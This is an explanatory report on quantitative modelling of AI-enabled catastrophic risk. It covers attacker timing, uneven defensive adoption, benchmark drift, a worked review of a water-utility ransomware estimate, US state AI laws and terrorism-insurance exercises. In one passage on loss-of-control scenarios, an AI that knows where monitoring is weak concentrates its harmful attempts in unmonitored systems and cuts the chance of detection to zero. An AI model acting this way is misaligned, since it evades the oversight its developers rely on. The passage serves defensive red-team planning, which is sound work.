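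Attackers can also choose when to act. Suppose an attack's chance of success each day is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 40%. A group that picks days at random succeeds 20% of the time, but one that waits for a chance of at least 30% succeeds 35% of the time against the same defences. Brown and Cox point out that an attempt's chance of success therefore depends partly on the attacker's patience. A patient group might also wait for a better AI model, so a year with few attacks wouldn't necessarily mean that interest had fallen.

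### Defenders who adopt AI at different speeds

SaferAI's models include AI's help to attackers but not defenders' response to it. An analyst can add that response by splitting susceptibility according to whether the target uses AI for defence:

Susceptibility = share with defensive AI × success rate against them + share without it × success rate against them

Suppose attackers' AI has raised their success rate from 5% to 10%, and defensive AI lowers it to 4% wherever a company installs it. If 80% of large companies have defensive AI, attacks on large companies succeed 5.2% of the time. If only 20% of small companies have it, attacks on them succeed 8.8% of the time. A single average for all companies would hide this difference. Even the separate averages would be too low if attackers could tell which companies lacked the protection, because they could attack only those and succeed 10% of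 the time in either group.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) identifies 44 ways AI could affect cyber conflict and finds no single answer to whether it will favour attackers or defenders. Small organisations can't afford large security teams or the best specialists, but they get some of their protection from others, including the developers who fix their software. If those developers use AI to find and fix flaws, small organisations that install the fixes can benefit without buying anything. An analyst may therefore need to estimate how quickly fixes spread as well as how many organisations buy defensive AI.

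Better protection can also change what people put at risk. In an example from the National Research Council, stronger flood defences encourage people to build on the flood plain, which increases the damage when the defences fail. Similarly, if a utility trusted its AI monitoring enough to dismiss the staff who can run its pumps by hand, it would have fewer outages, but they would last longer.

In a loss-of-control scenario, the attacker might know the defences very well. In the earlier example of monitoring inside a company, the company had a 97% chance of catching at least one of an AI's ten harmful attempts if they were spread randomly across its systems. An AI that knew which systems were unmonitored could make all ten attempts there, reducing that chance to zero. In some staged exercises, the people playing the AI should therefore know where the monitoring is weak.

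### Baselines and benchmarks that expire

Analysts need a baseline without AI to estimate uplift, and that baseline is disappearing. Jackson and colleagues warn in their workshop paper that criminals will use AI in ways that aren't obvious, and that estimating uplift may then require experiments with recruited participants. Researchers can recruit novices for these experiments but would struggle to recruit ransomware gangs.

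An analyst could instead compare each new AI system with those already available. This baseline is easier to observe and suits a developer deciding whether to release a model, but it conceals gradual growth in risk. If each of five releases raises risk by 20% over the previous level, risk ends up about 2.5 times as high as at the start, although no single comparison shows an increase of more than 20%. The analyst could see the total increase by also using a fixed baseline from a stated year, but the old figures become less relevant as companies change their software and criminals change their methods.

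A benchmark can also become outdated long before AI systems complete all its tasks, because the relationship between score and risk changes. Suppose experts in 2025 judged that an AI system scoring 50% would give attackers a 40% chance of completing some step. By 2027, the same score might correspond to a 25% chance because defences had improved, or a 60% chance because software for directing AI agents had improved.

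An analyst who replaces a benchmark can run several AI systems on both the old and the new one to see roughly how the scores correspond. The analyst still needs to question the experts again, because the scores alone don't show how attacks and defences have changed. Jackson and colleagues note a welcome move towards more realistic tests, such as the UK AI Security Institute's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for AI agents to attack. Results from these may track risk more closely, but they also depend on which defences the designers chose to simulate.

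### What the remedies cost

Each way of making a model less static requires more estimates. The table shows roughly how many are needed for a model with ten terms. The game has three defence plans and two targets, and the simulation has five kinds of attacker and four kinds of target.

| Remedy | Added estimates |
|---|---|
| Vary the share of attempts that move to another target | 1 |
| Update every quarter | No new terms, but 40 estimates a year instead of 10 |
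| Give each term a yearly growth rate | 10 |
| Give each term a separate value for each quarter | 30 |
| Attacker-defender game | 10: susceptibility for each plan and target, plus the attacker's gain and effort at each target |
| Agent-based simulation with three rules for each kind of attacker and target | 27 |
| Second model of the same size | 10 |

The easiest first step is to vary the share of attempts that move. If the same defence is best whether no attempts move or all of them do, the analyst may not need a more elaborate analysis. If the answer changes, Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation, which means choosing the plan whose worst expected loss is smallest. For the two utilities, that plan is to improve both, since its expected loss never exceeds $15 million a year. But if the gang would have stayed put, protecting North instead would have cut the loss to $8 million.

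**Frequent updating** keeps the model's structure but revises its terms as new evidence arrives on attackers, defences and AI. It is useful when those terms change slowly enough for the analyst to keep up. SaferAI's study of one ransomware scenario took eight weeks, so repeating it every quarter would take 32 weeks a year. An analyst could save time by updating only the terms that new evidence affects.

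Updating can also give false confidence. Brown and Cox quote an evaluation of a US military system for predicting political crises. Simple models that relied on whether a crisis was already under way came close to the target of 80% accuracy, but they missed every time a conflict started or stopped. An AI risk model that mostly repeated last year's attack rate could likewise score well until attacks surged.

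**Time-indexed terms** let the analyst state in advance how AI, defences and the number of attackers will change. A growth rate requires fewer estimates than a separate value for every quarter, but it can't represent a sudden jump, such as the release of an AI model that can write new kinds of exploit. Using quarterly values also increases the number of possible dependencies, from 45 pairs for ten terms to 780 pairs for 40 values, so the analyst would need to assume that most pairs are unrelated or share a few common causes.

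**Attacker-defender games** deal with displacement directly. In the simplest version, the defender works out the attacker's best response to each plan, then picks the plan with the best result. The National Research Council also proposed adding a third stage, in which the defender responds to the attack using whatever the earlier spending has provided. *Danger Zone* reports that American agencies have used such games to schedule patrols at Los Angeles airport and assign air marshals to flights.

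Game-theoretic models usually assume that both sides are rational and know a good deal about each other. Adversarial risk analysis, which *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* describes as a hybrid of game theory and risk analysis, drops the assumption that both sides share the same knowledge, so the analyst must estimate what the attacker believes. In any game, the analyst must also specify the attacker's goal, which is fairly easy for a ransomware gang, harder for a lone terrorist and mostly guesswork for a misaligned AI system. Ezell and co-authors warned that an analyst could gain an interesting insight into a game that doesn't match the real situation.

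**Agent-based simulation** represents many attackers and defenders separately, each following simple rules. For example, gangs might copy whichever attack recently paid best, while companies buy better defences after an attack on a competitor. The simulation can combine imitation, displacement and uneven adoption of AI, which no short formula does well. But several sets of rules might reproduce the same past losses and predict different future ones. The National Research Council made a related criticism of the DHS epidemic model, that it was more detailed than the data on any of the 28 biological agents could support. A simulation of gangs using AI would probably have the same problem, so it is more useful for exploring what could happen than for estimating yearly losses.

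Comparing several models shows whether a result depends on the structure of one of them. In 2006, DHS ran a simpler decision analysis alongside its event tree, and the two agreed on 75% to 80% of the priorities. That agreement doesn't prove the priorities were right, since both models could have shared mistaken assumptions about terrorists. The disagreements are probably more useful, because they show which 20% to 25% of the priorities depended on the choice of model. An analyst should examine those cases before spending money on them.

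## Reviewing an estimate and deciding what it can be used for

Most people who act on a risk estimate didn't produce it. Suppose a consultant gives a regulator a finished estimate for the water scenario, in which a criminal group using AI leaves at least 500,000 people without safe tap water for at least a week. The numbers here are invented. The last column shows the expected loss when one term moves to each end of its range and the others stay at their central values.

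| Term | Central value | 90% range | Loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts on large utilities per year | 40 | 10 to 160 | $6 million to $100 million |
| Chance of getting into the office network | 25% | 15% to 40% | $15 million to $40 million |
| Chance of crossing to the pump computers | 10% | 4% to 25% | $10 million to $63 million |
| Chance that the water then stays off for a week | 5% | 1% to 25% | $5 million to $125 million |
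| Loss per event | $500 million | $250 million to $1 billion | $13 million to $50 million |

The consultant's summary gives an expected loss of $77 million a year, with a 90% range of $2 million to $290 million. It recommends separating utilities' office networks from their pumps rather than training staff to run the pumps by hand.

### Six checks, in order

The regulator should first reproduce the arithmetic. Multiplying the central values gives 0.05 events and $25 million a year, about a third of the headline $77 million. The gap is legitimate here because the central values are medians, while the headline figure is the mean of a simulation with lognormal ranges. But the regulator needs to know whether the summary reports a median or a mean. Readers of the epidemic model had the same problem, because its published "expected deaths" were medians.

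The second check is to vary each term, as in the table's last column. The chance that the water stays off matters most, and the chance of getting into the office network matters least. This is a problem because hacking benchmarks provide far more evidence about break-ins than about whether staff can run pumps by hand. Jackson and colleagues also suggest checking whether the terms keep the same order of importance when different experts supply the inputs. If they do, the model is coherent, but it could still be wrong.

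The next thing to check is whether the probabilities depend on each other. Suppose a fifth of utilities are neglected, and attackers inside their office networks have a 30% chance of reaching the pumps and then a 17% chance of keeping the water off. At the other utilities, the chances are 5% and 2%. The averages are 10% and 5%, as in the consultant's table, but the chance of both steps succeeding is 1.1% instead of 0.5%. The expected loss rises from $25 million to $55 million a year, and the neglected utilities account for 93% of it.

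The regulator can then check whether the ranking of defences still holds. In the consultant's model, separating the networks cuts the chance of crossing from 10% to 3% and the loss to $7.5 million. Training cuts the chance that the water stays off from 5% to 2% and the loss to $10 million. Neglect can change this order, although mistakes about attempts, break-ins or the cost of an event can't. If the neglected utilities soon reconnect their networks for convenience, separation leaves a loss of $52 million, while training that works everywhere leaves $22 million. Before choosing, the regulator should find out which defence those utilities would maintain.

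The fifth check compares the model with past data. Suppose the consultant assumed that attackers without useful AI make 20 attempts a year, each with a 20% chance of getting in, which implies 12 break-ins in three years. If records from three years before capable AI show 11, the product of those two numbers looks about right, although 10 attempts a year at 40% would fit equally well. The record of week-long outages is much less informative, because twenty years without one would be 82% likely if the annual chance were 1% and still 36% likely if it were 5%. Jackson and colleagues warn that even where records of losses exist, sources can disagree so much about the damage that it is difficult to test a model against them.

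Finally, the regulator should look for omitted scenarios, preferably by having someone list ways to lose the water supply before reading the consultant's list. Suppose the consultant has 12 scenarios, the second person has 10, and six appear on both lists. If the two people searched independently and every scenario was equally easy to think of, the likely total is 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20. The two lists contain 16 different scenarios, so about four are missing from both. The number missing is probably higher, because people tend to overlook the same things.

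### Testing part of a model

Fully validating an estimate would require comparing the predicted rate of catastrophes with the actual rate. If the estimate were 5% a year, showing with 95% confidence that it was too high would take 60 years without a catastrophe, and by then neither the AI nor the utilities would resemble those in the model. Showing that the estimate was right or too low would require observing a series of the disasters that the model was meant to help prevent.

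Analysts can still test parts of a model. Jackson and colleagues recommend comparing the model's estimates with experimental results, such as those from trials of people working with and without AI, before adding those results to the model. If analysts add the results first, the estimates will match them, so the comparison won't test the model. The trial of novices in a biology laboratory worked as a test of this kind because forecasters had written down their predictions beforehand.

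The water regulator could do something similar by hiring testers to attack replicas of utility networks using AI. If the testers crossed to the pump computers in nine of 30 exercises, the 95% interval for their success rate would run from about 17% to 48%, and the consultant's 10% would look too low. The result would apply only to networks like the replicas, and it would not measure how many criminals would try.

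A reviewer should also ask for a list of the assumptions behind each term, with the supporting evidence and its date. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop generally agreed that new evidence should prompt an update, and that updating on a fixed schedule alone would not be enough. A much more capable AI model or a new kind of attack would justify an update. With a dated list, the regulator can see which terms such a development affects.

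### Matching the use to the evidence

Murray and colleagues propose using their models to choose defences, choose what to assess next and set risk thresholds. These uses require different things of the evidence, so an estimate can be good enough for one and useless for another.

| Use | What the evidence must establish | The water estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Rank defences | The order stays the same across plausible inputs | Not yet, because neglected utilities could reverse it |
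| Choose what to test next | Which terms cause most of the uncertainty | Good enough |
| Decide whether a defence is worth its price | Which side of the break-even point the loss is on | Depends on the price |
| Declare the risk acceptable | An upper bound that allows for omitted scenarios and model error | Inadequate |

Ranking defences requires only agreement on their order, but declaring a system safe requires an upper bound on the risk, which current models rarely provide. The top of the consultant's range, $290 million, is the upper end of the uncertainty about one scenario. It isn't an upper bound on the risk because it excludes an attack by a foreign state.

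### When the range points both ways

Suppose the training programme costs $30 million a year nationwide and removes 60% of the loss. It is then worth buying if the expected loss exceeds $50 million a year. Under the consultant's original estimate, the programme would save between about $1 million and $175 million a year. The central value for the loss, $25 million, is below the threshold and favours rejecting the programme, but the mean loss of $77 million favours buying it.

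A government that cares only about average costs should use the mean, so if it had to decide today, it should buy the training. But much of that mean comes from the top of the range for one term, the chance that the water stays off. The mean loss would fall to about $10 million if the regulator knew this chance was 1%, and rise to about $240 million if it knew the chance was 25%. The programme breaks even when the chance is slightly over 5%.

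The regulator could measure that chance by spending six months holding surprise exercises at 60 utilities, in which staff have to keep the water flowing without computers. If only one utility failed, that would be a fairly good reason not to buy the programme, and ten failures would be a strong reason to buy it. Three failures would not settle the decision, but the savings would then be close to the price, so a wrong choice would probably cost little.

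Waiting would mean losing about $8 million in expected net savings. Knowing the true chance would save about $7 million a year on average, because the government could avoid paying for a programme it didn't need. The exercises wouldn't reveal the chance exactly, but the delay looks worthwhile for a programme meant to last a decade.

### What regulators require

According to Murray and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration requires failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely to happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying. Nobody could confirm this rate by flying, because by the rule of three that would take three billion hours without such a failure. Engineers instead calculate it from the failure rates of parts they can test. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will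 fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours, provided nothing can disable both at once.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted safety goals in 1986. One is that a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of dying promptly in an accident. The agency's staff also use a benchmark of one core-damaging accident per 10,000 reactor-years. These goals guide the NRC's rules, but individual plants don't have to prove they meet them.

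Touzet and colleagues compared five industries, including these two, and found that all of them combine probability estimates with deterministic requirements, which a design must meet however unlikely the failure. For example, no single failure may bring down an aircraft. AI developers can't yet offer many such guarantees, because a model's internal workings come from training and aren't designed part by part. An AI regulator would therefore have to rely more on probability estimates, even though these are much weaker than aviation's.

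No AI law or code covered here sets a comparable limit on probability. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring the analysis itself. Measure 3.3 calls on signatories with the most advanced models to carry out systemic risk modelling, and the Code also calls for risk estimation. Jackson and colleagues note that the Code calls for "state of the art" methods without defining the term, and that experts disagree about which methods qualify. A developer could plausibly submit a fault tree, a Bayesian network or a written argument.

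California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, sets a threshold for harm. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's most advanced models will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

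- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The law doesn't specify how probable a risk must be to count as "material". An expected yearly loss wouldn't show whether a risk qualifies, because thousands of small phishing losses don't make a single incident, whatever their total. The water scenario also seems to fall outside the definition if the gang directs the AI closely. If the AI acted alone, the regulator would need the chance that one attack does more than $1 billion in damage. By the consultant's figures, 5% of successful attacks would cause losses that large, which gives a chance of about 0.25% a year at the central values. Some of the loss would be lost business, which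 may not count as property damage.

Large developers must publish a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model, and send the state regular summaries of the risk from using their models internally. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about these risks, although the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. They set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

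New York's RAISE Act now closely resembles SB 53. The first version covered harm to 100 or more people, required audits and prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Legislators removed the audits and the prohibition, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), adopts California's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

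Illinois has enacted a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). All three states' laws focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) fairly describes SB 53, which sets no risk limit, as a way to generate evidence for later policy.

These laws may not last in their present form. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains that an executive order of December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that two members of Congress, one from each party, drafted a bill in June 2026 to override state laws for three years. California, however, is moving toward more regulation. *California State Politics AI Safety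 Overview* (Moses, 2026) reports that the governor asked state agencies in September for recommendations on mandatory independent verification. As of mid-November, Moses found no state rule setting a safety standard that a model must meet before release.

### Asking insurers to price imaginary disasters

*We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes borrowing a method from terrorism insurance. Each year the US Treasury describes a hypothetical attack and requires insurers to estimate what it would cost them. In the 2026 exercise, terrorists blow up a fuel-laden cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while others attack a large cloud provider. The Treasury specifies the crash site and how quickly the cloud service recovers, so every insurer prices the same event. More than 90% of the relevant insurers respond, and the whole insurance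 programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

In FAIR terms, the exercise estimates only loss magnitude. One modelled attack on nuclear power plants caused losses of more than $240 billion. That implies an expected loss of about $240,000 a year if the annual chance of the attack is one in a million, and about $240 million if it is one in a thousand, but the exercise doesn't require insurers to estimate that chance. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that the discipline of underwriting would calm exaggerated fears of AI by playing down the least plausible catastrophes. The exercise seems unlikely to have that effect, because it doesn't assess how plausible a scenario is.

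Better figures for magnitude would still be valuable because the published costs of past worms are so unreliable. Insurers' answers would leave out uninsured losses, so an analyst should treat them as a lower bound on the harm to society. Agreement among insurers might also be weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. Moody's is developing a tool to help insurers sort the losses into categories, and if hundreds of companies relied on the same model of the damage, their answers would share its mistakes.

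Critics might object that an AI catastrophe could be global, with one disaster setting off others. Carpenter and colleagues reply that the harm from an AI-assisted epidemic or cyberattack would resemble harms that insurers already estimate, and that people also thought terrorism was uninsurable in 2001. Their reply works for those two cases but not for a permanent loss of control, because the Treasury couldn't specify when normal life would resume.

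Pricing a scenario is also easier than insuring against it. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that one software flaw can produce claims across an insurer's whole portfolio at once, so private insurers can't spread the risk as they do with house fires. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature, and recommends a federal database of AI incidents to supply the missing data on how often losses occur and how large they are. The database would help with the term the Treasury's exercise leaves out, at least for the smaller losses that happen often enough to count.

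### Precise numbers and the people who produce them

Readers could mistake an estimate of $77 million a year for a measurement. Jackson and colleagues report that workshop participants doubted that the available data justified more detailed models, because the extra detail can create a false sense of accuracy. Rounding helps a little. It would mislead the regulator less to report "probably between $2 million and $300 million a year, with most of the uncertainty in whether staff can run the pumps."

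Tuning is harder to detect. If the consultant lowered each of the five central values by a quarter, each would still be well inside its range, but the loss would fall from $25 million to $6 million. Raising each by a third would increase it to $105 million. A utility that wanted to avoid new rules and a company that sold security equipment could therefore get very different totals from their consultants, even if a reviewer could not call any single input unreasonable. This could happen without dishonesty if each consultant tended to resolve doubts in the client's favour.

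This is a serious objection to letting AI developers assess their own risk, but it isn't a reason to prefer verbal ratings to numbers. A developer can also change "moderate" to "low", and a reviewer will find that harder to trace than a change from 40 attempts to 30. The regulator can ask the consultant to settle the sources, the experts and the choice of mean or median before running the model. The regulator can then check whether the inputs that were open to judgement all push the estimate in the same direction.

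Some participants in the workshop thought developers should produce at least the baseline models, since they know their systems best, and that outsiders should challenge those models using independent information. Jackson and colleagues add that an organisation shouldn't help a developer with a risk model and later audit it, and they suggest assigning auditors at random. Random assignment would prevent a developer from choosing a lenient auditor, but the few people qualified to do the work may already have worked for most developers.

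Outside reviewers also need to see the inputs, some of which could help an attacker. Jackson and colleagues favour tiered disclosure, which means sharing a model's broad findings widely and its more detailed scenarios, values and structure with trusted technical bodies. For the water estimate, the consultant could publish the overall range and the main source of uncertainty, but give the detailed pathway and the names of the neglected utilities only to the regulator.
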